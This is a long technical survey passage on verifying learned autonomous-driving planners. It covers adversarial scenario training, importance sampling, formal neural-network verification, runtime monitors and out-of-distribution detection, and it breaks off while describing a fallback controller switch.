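The table gives collision rates in NeuroNCAP after training on different sets of 50 scenes, averaged over three training runs.

| Extra training scenes | SparseDrive | DiffusionDrive |
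|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 37.5% |
| Recoveries from a disturbed position | 23.8% | 34.7% |
| Scripted stationary and oncoming cars | 17.9% | 34.3% |
| Near misses aimed at no planner | 19.1% | 38.8% |
| Attacks aimed at the other planner | 15.7% | 30.8% |
| Attacks aimed at this planner | 12.2% | 19.2% |

Better answers account for part of the gain. When the researchers kept the scripted scenes and replaced only the answers with calculated escapes, DiffusionDrive's rate fell from 34.3% to 30.8%. Attacks aimed at the planner itself still had a large advantage. The two planners also had different weaknesses. Most successful attacks on DiffusionDrive were cut-ins, while those on SparseDrive included head-on approaches and cars braking in front. A fixed library of difficult scenes could therefore expose one planner's faults and miss another's.

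The surrogates predicted only 57% of SparseDrive's collisions and 54% of DiffusionDrive's on recorded scenes. Every attack used a single car, with no pedestrians or cyclists. Head-on encounters remained the most dangerous kind after training.

A second group also scored planners only on avoidable crashes. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) reports that the learned planner Flow Planner caused a collision or left the road in 18% of avoidable generated scenes, compared with 4% of the scenes they were generated from. For Diffusion Planner, the figures were 13% and 3%.

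### From a list of crashes to a crash rate

These percentages do not measure risk on the road. SparseDrive's 12.2% is its collision rate in scenes designed to cause collisions, and such scenes may occur in real traffic once every thousand miles or once every billion. *TeraSim* (2025) explains that a set of predefined scenarios cannot yield a crash rate because it does not reflect how often each scenario occurs.

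Testing only the hardest cases cannot replace estimating the failure rate, because a car that passes a critical test may fail a milder one. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports that eight autopilots lacked the consistency needed to rule this out. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, cite a finding that over 90% of crashes involving autonomous vehicles happen without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. That is a good reason to test ordinary driving, but unusual conditions can still be more dangerous per mile. If they account for 1% of miles and 10% of crashes, for example, they are 11 times as dangerous per mile as ordinary conditions.

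Importance sampling makes dangerous situations common in the simulator and then corrects for having done so. Let P(x) be the probability of situation x in ordinary traffic, q(x) its probability in the altered simulator, and I(x) equal 1 if the car crashes and 0 if it does not. The estimated crash probability after n runs is

p ≈ (1/n) Σ I(xᵢ) · P(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ).

The ratio P/q is the weight of a run. Suppose a sharp cut-in occurs in 1 of 10,000 ordinary runs and makes the car crash 1% of the time, so the crash probability p is one in a million. If a tester makes half of all runs cut-ins, each cut-in run has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. In 20,000 runs, about 10,000 are cut-ins and 100 end in crashes, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0002 / 20,000, or one in a million. The relative error is 10%, the same as with 100 million random runs.

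The method is unbiased, meaning right on average, as long as q is above zero wherever a crash is possible. A single estimate can still be badly wrong. Suppose the car also always crashes in another situation, one that the tester has not thought of and that occurs in one in a million ordinary runs. The true crash probability is then two in a million. But the 10,000 runs of ordinary traffic have only a 1% chance of including that situation, so 99 testers in 100 will still get an estimate of about one in a million, and the other will get about 101 in a million.

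### Teaching the traffic when to attack

Choosing q is the hard part when dozens of cars make decisions ten times a second. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) trained a neural network to choose it. Most of the surrounding cars drive normally, but at selected moments the network sets the probability that one of them makes a dangerous move. Its reward depends on the precision of the resulting estimate. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed on a related task because so few moments in traffic affect whether a crash happens. The method therefore deletes the uneventful moments, 99.3% of the steps in that task, and trains on the rest, which is why it is called "dense".

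On a simulated two-lane highway, the tested car crashed about once in 310 runs, roughly 20,000 times as often as in ordinary simulated traffic. After weighting, the estimated crash rates agreed. Reaching a set precision took 91,000 runs on average instead of 190 million, about 2,100 times fewer. The reduction in runs was smaller than the increase in crashes because the crashes carry unequal weights. Feng and colleagues then put a real car on two test tracks and surrounded it with simulated traffic. They needed 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other, and they calculate that ordinary traffic would have required more than 20 million on each.

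The later work keeps the principle and turns it into an examination. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), the dangerous car's behaviour is a weighted average,

q(u) = (1 − ε) P(u) + ε C(u),

where u is a manoeuvre, C favours manoeuvres likely to cause a crash, and ε sets the share of danger. Since some ordinary behaviour always remains, no manoeuvre drops out, and the weight of one decision cannot exceed 1/(1 − ε). Liu and colleagues combine this test with a second one resembling a human driving test, made up of set tasks such as following a car or handling a cut-in. An outside body could run both without access to the software.

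The estimate is still only as accurate as P. If real drivers cut in three times as often as the traffic model assumes, the true risk from cut-ins is three times the estimate, and more runs will not reveal the error. Feng and colleagues modelled moving vehicles and the shape of the road, and left factors such as weather and temporary changes to later work. A coned-off lane or a police traffic break therefore had zero probability in their tests, and weighting the results cannot correct for the omission.

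### Counting what nobody has seen

A fleet's records can give a rough idea of how much is missing. Suppose engineers have sorted N unusual encounters into types, and N₁ of those types have occurred exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next encounter is of a new type as

P(new) ≈ N₁ / N.

If one encounter is removed at random from the records, its type will be missing from the rest only if that type occurred once. This is true of N₁ of the N encounters.

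If a fleet has logged 10,000 unusual encounters in 200 million miles, and 600 of them were of types seen only once, the next unusual encounter has a 6% chance (600/10,000) of being a new type. At one unusual encounter per 20,000 miles, the fleet meets a new type about every 330,000 miles, or 12 times a week if it drives 4 million miles a week.

The estimate of how often new types of things appear depends on how engineers define a type. Treating a toolbox and a ladder as different types, instead of grouping all such things as "object on the road", raises it from near zero to a high rate. The estimate is also valid only if future driving resembles past driving, so it does not apply in a new city. It does not measure how dangerous the new things are.

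Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued that when there are many kinds of surprise, each of them rare, developers can achieve only so much by fixing the ones they have already met. Two hypothetical fleets that each meet a dangerous surprise once in 100,000 miles illustrate this.

| | Few common surprises | Long tail |
|---|---|---|
| Number of types | 10 | 100,000 |
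| Each type occurs once in | 1 million miles | 10 billion miles |
| Surprises in 200 million miles | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Different types among them | 10 | about 1,980 |
| Reduction if engineers fix every type they met | nearly 100% | about 2% |

Both fleets had the same number of surprises per mile, and both engineering teams have fixed everything they saw, but only the first fleet is much safer afterwards. The Good–Turing estimate reflects this difference: it is close to zero for the first fleet and about 98% for the second.

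### The case for large fleets

Companies with large fleets can argue that the risk from rare situations can be estimated without listing them. A crash rate measured on real roads includes every kind of event in its true proportion and doesn't depend on a traffic model that could be wrong. If a fleet drives a billion miles without a serious crash in a situation new to it, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 3 per billion miles on the combined rate of all such crashes, however many types there are. Human drivers on Waymo's benchmark have about 210 serious crashes of all kinds over that distance, so new situations may add little to the total harm.

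They can also dispute the assumption that each fix prevents only one type of failure. A network that learns to brake for a fallen ladder may also brake for a toolbox. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* argues that safety improves faster as cars cover more miles on different roads and in different weather. Seyam and colleagues' results support the idea that one fix can prevent several types, since 50 scenes roughly halved the collisions in a simulator the scenes did not come from. As a counterexample, Waymo's cars entered more closed freeway lanes after an update meant to prevent this.

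The first answer is stronger, and it holds for the average risk of a fleet that is already driving. It cannot help a company decide whether to release a car, because the evidence arrives only after the car has shared the road with the public. It also requires miles that are reasonably independent. Waymo's cars crossed thousands of dark traffic signals in San Francisco, but together those crossings count as only one trial of how the fleet handles a citywide power cut.

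## What can be proved about a driving network?

Road tests and simulations cover only a sample of possible situations, so they can always miss a failure. Formal verification proves mathematically that a property holds for every input in a defined set, including inputs nobody has tried. The proof requires exact definitions of the set and the property, and it applies only to that set and property.

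### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with one input x, between 0 and 1, and one output

y = 1 − ReLU(2x − 1) − ReLU(1 − 2x).

A ReLU (rectified linear unit) is a common building block of neural networks. It leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. Suppose x is the thickness of fog, y is the resulting steering error, and the car is safe as long as y is at most 0.5.

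Suppose a tester tries both extremes. At x = 0 the two ReLU terms are 0 and 1, so y = 0. At x = 1 they are 1 and 0, so y is 0 again and both tests pass. But at x = 0.5 both terms are 0 and y = 1, twice the limit. The network fails for every x between 0.25 and 0.75, which is half the range. A third test at x = 0.5 would have found the failure, but testing every combination of three values for a thousand inputs would take 3¹⁰⁰⁰ tests.

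Bound propagation starts from the whole input range instead of chosen points. In its simplest form, it carries an interval through the network. As x runs from 0 to 1, 2x − 1 runs from −1 to 1, so its ReLU lies between 0 and 1, as does the other ReLU term. The output must therefore lie between 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 and 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. The true range is 0 to 1, so this interval is too wide, but an interval found this way always contains every possible output. The upper bound of 1 would prove the network safe for a limit of 1.2. It can't show whether the network is safe for a limit of 0.5, because an upper bound above the limit can come from a real failure or a loose calculation.

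The lower end is loose because the calculation allows both terms to equal 1 at once, although one of them is always 0. Splitting the range at x = 0.5 removes the error but requires two calculations instead of one. Below 0.5, the first term is 0 and the second lies between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 1. The upper half gives the same result.

CROWN, a widely used method, replaces the intervals with straight lines, which keep track of how each term depends on x. If the input z of a ReLU can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, then

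αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

In the example, l = −1 and u = 1, so the upper lines are x for the first term and 1 − x for the second. These add up to 1, so y cannot fall below 0. The lower lines cancel if both use the same α, so y cannot exceed 1. The method thus finds the exact range without splitting. In a network with many layers, the lines become less accurate from layer to layer, and later versions of CROWN tighten them by adjusting α and splitting.

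A complete solver always reaches a definite answer, given enough time. *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains* (Amir, Maayan and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. The user supplies the network, a condition on the input, and a condition on the output that describes a failure, such as y > 0.5. The solver either returns an input that causes the failure or reports that none exists. Reluplex, a solver from 2017, and its successors use the fact that every ReLU is either on, passing its input through, or off. Once the solver has fixed all these states, the network is a linear formula. With the first ReLU off and the second on, for example, x is at most 0.5 and y = 2x, so the solver can return x = 0.4, where y = 0.8. But n ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states, so the solver needs bounds to rule out most of them without checking each one.

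### How large a network can the tools handle?

Researchers compare such tools every year, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 of them. In one benchmark, 45 small networks, each with 300 ReLUs, advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. When researchers first verified these networks, some questions took days and some runs never finished. In 2026 three tools answered all 186 questions within a limit of about two minutes per question. The winner, α,β-CROWN, answered 3,164 of the 3,373 questions (94%) in the main part of the competition. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code.

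The largest network in the competition, an image classifier called VGG16, has 138 million parameters (adjustable numbers). Its size alone makes the tools look more powerful than they are, because difficulty also depends on how much of the input may change, and some of the 18 questions about VGG16 allow only a single pixel to change. The vision transformers, whose design is closer to that of recent driving models, have fewer than 80,000 parameters and only two or three layers. The winner solved 38 of 60 questions about much smaller image classifiers. In earlier runs, 36 of those 60 questions had each taken α,β-CROWN more than 100 seconds.

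The tools can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, including the winner, which gave one. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require every claim that no failure exists to come with a proof that a separate program can check. Many of the methods also assume exact arithmetic, but a real processor rounds at every step, so an input very close to the limit may fail in the car even though the proof covers it.

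### Steering through every strength of fog

The fog in the toy example is based on an experiment at Western Michigan University. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, trained four networks to steer a car in CARLA from a single camera. Two drove on a highway and two on an arterial road with tighter bends. On each road, one network trained only in clear conditions and the other in a mixture of clear conditions, fog, night and low sun. An ordinary program kept the car at a steady 20 mph.

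Verification gets harder as networks grow, so the researchers used DAgger to train a large teacher network for each road, trained smaller student networks to copy it, and verified only the students. The highway students have 5,152 and 15,456 ReLUs. The arterial road needed sharper images, and its students have 50,944 and 101,888 ReLUs. The largest student is nearly as big as its teacher, which has about 107,000.

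Next they had to turn "fog" into a set of images. Verification researchers usually let every pixel change independently by a small amount. A set of this kind that is large enough to include a night-time image also includes images that no camera could take. Ghalan and colleagues instead rendered each camera position twice, once in clear conditions and once in degraded ones, and took every blend of the two:

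x(s) = x_clear + s · (x_degraded − x_clear), with 0 ≤ s ≤ 1.

Thousands of pixels now depend on one unknown, the strength s. The researchers first tried a standard formula for fog. Its images resembled the simulator's fairly well, but the network reacted to them far more strongly than to the simulator's own fog. The researchers left out rain because CARLA draws it partly at random, which two fixed images cannot represent.

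The safety limit comes from the width of the lane. The lane is 3.5 metres wide and the car 2.164 metres, which leaves 0.668 metres on each side of a centred car. At speed v and with a wheelbase L, a constant steering error Δδ turns the car at a rate of vΔδ/L. After t seconds the car points vΔδt/L away from the direction of the lane and drifts sideways at v times that angle. Over T seconds the drift adds up to

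v²T²Δδ / 2L.

With v = 8.94 m/s, L = 3.005 m and T = 1.85 s, the drift reaches 0.668 metres when the steering error is 0.84 degrees. The networks output steering as a fraction of 70 degrees, so the tolerance is 0.84/70 = 0.0120.

CROWN then calculates, at points about 14 metres apart along the lap, how far a blended image can move the steering from its value on the clear image. It divides the range of s into 16 pieces to keep the bounds tight. The researchers allow a different strength at every point, average the deviations over the lap, and certify the network if the average can never exceed 0.0120 in either direction. The arterial road has 133 points, so driving every combination of ten strengths per point would take 10¹³³ laps. The calculation takes a few minutes on one graphics processor.

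They also drove each of the 16 cases at full strength, three laps at a time. The distances below are the furthest the car's centre strayed from the middle of the lane. The limit is 0.67 metres.

| Road and training | Clear | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear only | 0.28 m, certified | 0.40 m, certified | Left lane, refused | Left lane, refused |
| Highway, mixed | 0.12 m, certified | 0.11 m, certified | 0.26 m, certified | 0.16 m, certified |
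| Arterial, clear only | 0.42 m, certified | Left lane, refused | Left lane, refused | Left lane, refused |
| Arterial, mixed | 0.40 m, certified | 0.59 m, refused | 0.30 m, refused | 0.67 m, certified |

The four certificates for clear conditions are trivial, since a clear image does not differ from itself. The verdict matched the network's driving in ten of the other 12 cases, and no certified network in those 12 left its lane.

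On the arterial road, the network trained only in clear conditions behaved like the toy example. Its average steering error was 0.69 of the tolerance in full-strength fog and 0.37 in full-strength low sun. An engineer who applied the formula only to the two end images would have certified both cases. But the error was 1.01 times the tolerance at 41% fog and 1.87 times at 60% low sun. Ghalan and colleagues calculated these intermediate failures from the network's weights and have not yet tested them by driving.

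### How far the steering certificates can be trusted

The arterial network with mixed training drove cleanly in fog and at night, but the method could not verify it in either condition. No single strength of fog or darkness breaks the tolerance, but the researchers found sequences of strengths along the road for which the network's own outputs exceed it, by 18% in fog and 21% at night. The refusals are therefore correct for the set as defined, and not a result of loose bounds. The set is wider than real conditions, though, because fog is patchy but would hardly take on the worst possible density every 14 metres, and darkness is even less likely to vary this way. There is some independent reason for caution about fog. The researchers trained 16 more networks for the arterial road and gave them a stricter driving test. None passed, and every network that got as far as driving in fog failed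 there.

The ten matches are weaker evidence than they look. The clear-trained arterial network left its lane in full-strength fog and low sun, where the calculated error was within tolerance. The verdict was right only because of larger errors at 41% and 60% strength. Those errors cannot have pushed the car out of its lane, because the car never drove at those strengths. Averaging over the lap may have hidden the true cause. By the researchers' formula, a steering error of twice the tolerance takes the car out of its lane in 1.3 seconds, but if it occurs at only two of the 133 points, it adds only 3% of the tolerance to the average. The researchers chose the average because judging by the worst single image rejected networks that drove well.

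A certified network can also drive poorly. In low sun, the mixed-trained arterial network used up its margin of 0.67 metres and was still certified. The method limits only how much the low sun changes the steering, and this network already strayed 0.40 metres in clear conditions.

The researchers did not measure T = 1.85 s on the car. They fitted it to the highway laps, at the point where cars began to leave the lane, so agreement on the highway is partly guaranteed by the fit. They kept the same value for the arterial road, which makes that road the fairer test. The highway verdicts hold under quite large changes in T, but the finding about 41% fog would change if T were 1.83 s, because the error would then be within tolerance.

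Blended images also differ from real fog. Suppose that dense fog lets through 90% of the light from a nearby lane marking and 10% from a distant one. Fog half as dense lets through 95% and 32%. An equal blend of the clear and foggy images gives 95% and 55%, so the distant marking is much easier to see than it would be on the road, and no other value of s matches both markings. Similarly, an equal blend of a noon image and a headlit night image does not look like dusk. The study also covers only steering at a constant speed, so its certificates don't establish whether a car would slow down in fog, which a careful driver would do first.

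### Collision freedom without a time limit

The steering study bounds what a network does with individual images, while *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) covers the motion of the car itself. The network in this paper drives in one lane of a highway and repeatedly chooses to brake, hold its speed or accelerate. KeYmaera X is a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof, and it handles systems in which software decisions alternate with continuous motion.

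The proof covers the car together with a monitor that checks each choice. When the car is behind another one, the monitor permits an acceleration a only if the gap between them is larger than

v²/2b − v_f²/2B + (1 + a/b)(vT + ½aT²).

Here v and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, b is the braking the rear car can always deliver, B is the front car's hardest braking, and T is the longest time between two decisions. The first two terms compare the cars' stopping distances. The last adds the extra distance the rear car needs if it does not start braking until its next decision. If the rear car would stop before then, a simpler condition applies.

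The formula is another form of the following distance from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. For two cars at 20 m/s with T = 0.5 s, b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², it again requires a gap of 43.2 metres before the rear car may accelerate at 3 m/s². Holding speed requires a gap of at least 35 metres, and braking is safe at 25 metres or more. At 38 metres, the network may therefore hold its speed or brake. If it commands acceleration, the monitor brakes instead.

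The argument is an induction. If the gap is large enough for braking to work at one decision, every permitted choice leaves it large enough at the next, so the cars never collide however long the trip lasts. The proof needs several assumptions:

- The two cars share one lane, and neither reverses or exceeds a known top speed.
- The front car never brakes harder than B, and the rear car's brakes always deliver at least b.
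- The controller decides at least once every T seconds, with correct positions and speeds.
- The gap is large enough at the start.

Within these limits, the front car may speed up or brake at any moment. A similar proof covers the case where the driverless car is in front.

Prebet and colleagues then asked whether the network would be safe without the monitor. The network had two layers of 256 ReLUs, and when they presented the work they reported that it had no crashes in 1,000 simulated drives. A solver searched all situations with two cars in 3.6 hours and found 14,917 regions in which the network chose an unsafe action. Simulating an example from each region produced 538 crashes, all of which the car could have avoided by braking. In another 1,000 drives in which the front car braked hard, the network crashed in 99.6% without the monitor and in none with it.

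The network had failed to learn about hard braking because the cars in its training simulator rarely braked hard. The researchers trained a smaller network, with two layers of 16 ReLUs, among cars that often made emergency stops. It also completed 1,000 drives without a crash, even with cars braking ahead, but the solver still found 11,059 unsafe regions. Neither network met the specification on its own. The proof holds because of a one-line formula, and would hold for any other network.

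The simulator departed from the written specification in ways that would have undermined the proof. In its default setting, "brake" lowered a car's target speed by one step, so a car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would speed up to 15 m/s. The simulator also moved the cars in small jumps, which caused some collisions that disappeared when the researchers made the jumps smaller. Somebody also has to check each of a real car's brakes, sensors and software against the proof's assumptions.

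### Guarantees for a system too large to analyse

The steering certificates and the highway study's search for unsafe regions both depend on analysing the network's weights, which is impractical for a whole driving system. QuantiVA, like the highway monitor, treats the system as a black box. In *QUANTIVA*, Li, Qin and colleagues applied it to Interfuser, an end-to-end model that then led the public ranking of systems in CARLA. They simulated five kinds of event: a car ahead braking, a pedestrian walking in front, a car cutting in, a pedestrian crossing, and a car running a red light. Four of these took place at two locations and the fifth at one, making nine cases. Each case had up to 12 parameters, eight for the weather and the rest for speeds, distances and braking. Interfuser passed a run if it stayed at least 0.2 metres from all other road users.

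The method has four steps:

1. Simulate many combinations of parameters θ and record the smallest distance ρ(θ) in each run.
2. Train a small network f, with two layers of 50 ReLUs, to predict that distance from the parameters.
3. Run fresh simulations and find the largest prediction error λ among them.
4. Use a solver to prove that f(θ) − λ is at least 0.2 metres for every θ.

The fourth step is a proof about f, and f is linked to Interfuser only by statistics. With the settings used here, 1,582 fresh simulations give 99.9% confidence that the error exceeds λ for at most 1% of parameter combinations, so Interfuser may still crash in up to 1% of them. That probability bound alone is no stronger than what 688 random runs without a failure would establish. But QuantiVA also shows where the danger lies, because it can divide the parameters into regions and judge each one separately.

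Interfuser failed in four of the nine cases. In two cases the proof succeeded for all parameters. In the other three, the researchers found no failure but could not complete the proof for the full range, so only the statistical guarantee applied. They then searched for crashes in four of the five cases without a known failure, using a genetic algorithm, which generates new tests from the most dangerous earlier ones. In 14 days it found six violations among 3,150 runs of one case, which had only the statistical guarantee. Such a guarantee allows rare failures.

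The most useful result for predicting an unfamiliar system is that poor predictions revealed faults that a collision test would have missed. In some of the safe cases, the distances f predicted were wrong by several metres or more, although the runs differed only modestly. Li and colleagues looked for the reason and found that Interfuser sometimes stopped in the middle of the road. It halted for red lights that were still far away, and once for a light that did not exist. It also braked repeatedly for the same stop line, but none of this behaviour caused a collision.

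The solver needed about three seconds per case, but the simulations took 390 hours on average. The ranges were also narrow, and in the emergency-braking case the car ahead was travelling at only 2 to 2.5 m/s, about 8 km/h. Li and colleagues state that the method cannot yet be applied directly to real roads, because real roads cannot be described by a few parameters and nobody can sample real situations uniformly at random.

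### What is missing for a production planner

Size is the most obvious obstacle. A vision-language-action model can have billions of parameters, more than ten times as many as the largest network in the verification competition. A company could train a small network to imitate its planner and verify that one, but the proof would apply to the car only if the small network drove it. Every software update also changes the weights and requires a new proof. Still, the time needed to verify the aircraft networks fell from days to two minutes in under a decade, so size may prove to be the easiest obstacle to overcome.

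Describing real scenes as mathematical sets is harder. One competition benchmark involves proving that an image classifier tolerates small camera movements, some as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. Another joins the network under test to one that generates pictures of a car at a given distance, so that a few numbers describe a whole range of images. The proof then covers only the images the generator can produce. If it never produces a toolbox, the proof holds regardless of how the planner would respond to one. Verification can cover the cases that fall between those people have thought of, but it cannot identify the kinds of case they have missed.

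Other road users make the sets larger still. The steering certificates leave them out, and the highway proof includes one other vehicle, in the same lane. A proof about the swerve around the toolbox would have to include the driver behind, and its result, as with reachability analysis, would depend on the assumptions about that driver.

Finally, researchers have not agreed on what to prove. Each of the three studies chose its own property: staying in the lane, never touching the other car, or keeping 0.2 metres away. The swerve around the toolbox avoids a collision but leaves the lane, so it would fail the steering study's criterion. Interfuser stopped needlessly but kept the required distance, and the Waymo cars drove through closed freeway lanes without hitting anyone. Engineers can write "no collision" in one line of logic, but they cannot yet formally define "drives competently in a situation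 that nobody foresaw", and even a fast solver needs a formal definition of the property it is meant to prove.

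## Can a car recognise that it is outside what was tested, and what should it do then?

The neural network in the highway proof failed its specification, but the car was still safe because a one-line formula checked every choice before the car acted on it. The formula is a runtime monitor, a component that checks the planner while the car drives and can override it. With a monitor, a developer can show before release that the planner is usually safe and that the monitor, which is simpler, catches its unsafe choices, instead of having to show that the planner is safe in every situation it could meet.

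A monitor that catches the planner's dangerous plans can save a lot of testing. Suppose the aim is at most one uncaught dangerous plan in 100 million miles. By the rule of three, showing this for the planner alone would take 300 million miles without a dangerous plan. If a monitor misses at most one dangerous plan in 1,000, the planner may produce one every 100,000 miles, which takes only 300,000 miles without a dangerous plan to show. The developer must also show that the monitor catches 3,000 dangerous plans without a miss, but a simulator can supply those plans. The calculation holds only if the simulated plans resemble the ones the car will produce. For example, a monitor that catches nearly every dangerous plan in simulated cut-ins may still miss every plan to drive into a coned-off lane.

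### Measuring how unfamiliar a scene is

One type of monitor estimates whether a scene is out-of-distribution, most directly by measuring its distance from the training data. The planner's network turns each scene into a list of numbers, called features, and the monitor compares the new list with those from training. It can use the distance to the few nearest lists, or the distance to the average of all the training lists, scaled by how much each feature usually varies. The monitor can miss unfamiliar scenes because it relies on the network's own features. If nothing in training depended on small objects in the road, a lane with a toolbox in it may produce almost the same features as an empty lane.

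Another measure of how unfamiliar an image is is reconstruction error, which Yu and colleagues list among earlier methods of predicting misbehaviour. It comes from an autoencoder, a network that learns from training images to compress an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuild the image from them. A poor copy suggests that the image is unfamiliar. But the error also depends on how much of the image is hard to copy, so an unfamiliar object such as a small toolbox may add less error than the leaves of an ordinary tree.

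A third approach compares several networks. Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, trained a group of networks to imitate the same expert, each with different starting values and a different random sample of the data. In familiar scenes, the data push all the networks towards similar answers. In unfamiliar scenes they are free to differ. The measure of disagreement is

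u(y) = Var_k [ log q_k(y | x) ],

where q_k(y | x) is the probability density that network k assigns to the expert taking path y in scene x, and Var_k is the variance across the networks. If three networks give log values of −2.2, −2.0 and −1.8, the variance is 0.03. If they give −9, −4 and −2, it is 8.7.

The planner also used the networks to choose a path. It rated each path by the lowest score any network gave it, then took the path with the highest rating. Filos and colleagues trained the planner in one CARLA town and tested it on features that the town lacked. The table gives the share of successful drives, with standard errors, for this planner and an earlier one that used a single network.

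| Unfamiliar feature | One network | Several networks |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual turns | 74% ± 11 | 87% ± 14 |
| Hills | 70% ± 11 | 88% ± 13 |
| Roundabouts | 20% ± 9 | 42% ± 6 |

For each method, the researchers then took 50 scenes that had ended in a crash and examined the signals from four seconds before it. Disagreement among the networks was a useful warning, but the single network's own probability was not. A network can be confident about a scene that resembles nothing in its training. Several networks can also be confident about such a scene, because they learned from the same expert and may share a mistake. The planner still failed on more than half of its roundabout drives.

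### What Redoubt catches and what it misses

*REDOUBT* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) combines two checks, so a plan passes only if the scene looks familiar and the plan looks safe.

For the scene check, a network learns to turn random numbers, step by step, into the features that the planner produces in familiar scenes. Running this process backwards from a new scene shows how likely that scene's features would be among familiar ones. Redoubt combines the result with the planner's confidence in its candidate paths. For the plan check, another network estimates the chance that the chosen path leads to an at-fault collision or leaves the road. Recorded driving contains few such violations, so the researchers trained this network on a score that rises as a path gets closer to obstacles or the road edge.

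The tests of Redoubt used four learned planners and nuPlan, which sorts its scenes into 73 types. The planners were trained only on the more common half of the types, which make up 95% of the data and counted as familiar. The rest, such as driving through a drop-off area, counted as unfamiliar.

In simulated traffic that reacted to the car, Redoubt's scene check missed 61% of unfamiliar scenes, averaged over the four planners, when set to raise false alarms on 5% of familiar ones. The best older method missed 74%, so Redoubt is an improvement, but it still misses most unfamiliar scenes. In open-loop tests, it missed 55%. The plan check's problem is false alarms. When set to catch 95% of at-fault collisions, it also flagged 58% of the plans that caused none.

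The two checks together flagged 90.5% of the scenes that Wang and colleagues count as potentially unsafe. The paper gives no false-alarm rate for the combination, and a monitor that flagged every scene would reach 100%. The scene check catches only 39% of unfamiliar scenes at a 5% false-alarm rate, so the combined system's false-alarm rate is probably well above 5%. Wang and colleagues also count an alarm as correct in any unfamiliar scene, even if the planner drove through it without a violation.

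Stranger scenes might be easier to detect. A drop-off area in a city covered by the planner's training data still looks much like ordinary traffic, but a tornado does not.

### Why most alarms are false

Even a much better detector would mostly raise false alarms, because dangerous scenes are so rare. Suppose one scene in 100,000 is dangerous, and a detector catches 99% of dangerous scenes and raises a false alarm on 1% of ordinary ones. The chance that an alarm is correct is

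(0.99 × 0.00001) / (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.001.

In 10 million scenes, 100 of them dangerous, the detector would catch 99 of the dangerous ones and raise false alarms on 1% of the rest, or 99,999 scenes. About 999 in 1,000 alarms would be wrong. For half the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.001%.

If each scene lasts ten seconds, the car has a false alarm about every 17 minutes. A fleet that covers 4 million miles a week at an average of 20 mph would have about 720,000 false alarms a week. Remote staff could not review that many, since they could not keep up with far fewer requests during the San Francisco power cut.

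A monitor can wait for more evidence before it acts. For example, it can compare its forecasts of other cars with what those cars then do, and raise an alarm when the pattern of errors changes. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) treats this as a trade-off between the average time to a false alarm and the delay in detecting a real change. Suppose the detector above must raise three alarms in a row, half a second apart, before the car responds. If the errors were independent, false alarms would drop to one in a million, and the detector would still catch 97% of dangerous scenes. But at freeway speed the car would travel 30 metres during the extra second. The errors are also unlikely to be independent, because a shadow that triggers one alarm will probably trigger the next two.

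### Checking the plan against the road

A monitor can also check whether the planned path leaves the road or hits something, regardless of how familiar the situation is. *Guarded Latent TransFuser with a Risk-Aware Decision Layer* (Shu, Hong and Guo, 2026) measured what such checks add to the learned planner LTF, using four basic safeguards and leaving the planner unchanged. The safeguards hold a stationary car in place, release it once the vehicle ahead has moved off, stop it behind a vehicle or crossing road user, and replace a path that leaves the road. All four rely on the planner's own map of the surroundings, which it produces from the camera images.

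The table gives results for 3,625 simulated five-second scenes. An incident is an at-fault collision or leaving the road, and the score also rewards progress.

| System | Scenes with an incident | At-fault collisions | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 103 | 11 | 0.936 |
| With the four safeguards | 90 | 10 | 0.924 |
| With a retrained path generator as well | 57 | 7 | 0.933 |
| Full system | 45 | 7 | 0.957 |

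The safeguards prevented only 13 of the 103 incidents. In most incidents the car crossed the road edge by a few decimetres, at a place where the planner's map still showed road. The safeguard used the same wrong map, so it accepted the path. Most of the improvement came from a second path generator, which Shu and colleagues trained with accurate maps to keep a margin from the edge.

The four safeguards looked much better on a hidden test set, where they raised the distance per incident from 0.83 km to 1.96 km. But 1,000 scenes of this length add up to only about 22 km, so the improvement is a drop from roughly 27 incidents to 11.

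The added layer does not include cyclists in its map, and if one of its modules has an internal error, it passes on the planner's path unchanged. Some of these gaps come from the layer's design rather than from the idea of checking a path. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) describes a check that adds no trained component and uses boxes around the vehicles to test whether a path is feasible. This geometry is easy to verify, but the check still depends on the boxes being in the right places.

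### Handing over to a fallback

Once a monitor has rejected a plan, something else has to drive. In a two-channel design, the learned planner drives while its commands pass the check, and a simpler controller takes over when they do not. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) expresses the switch as

u = u_planner if u_planner is admissible, and u = u_fallback otherwise,

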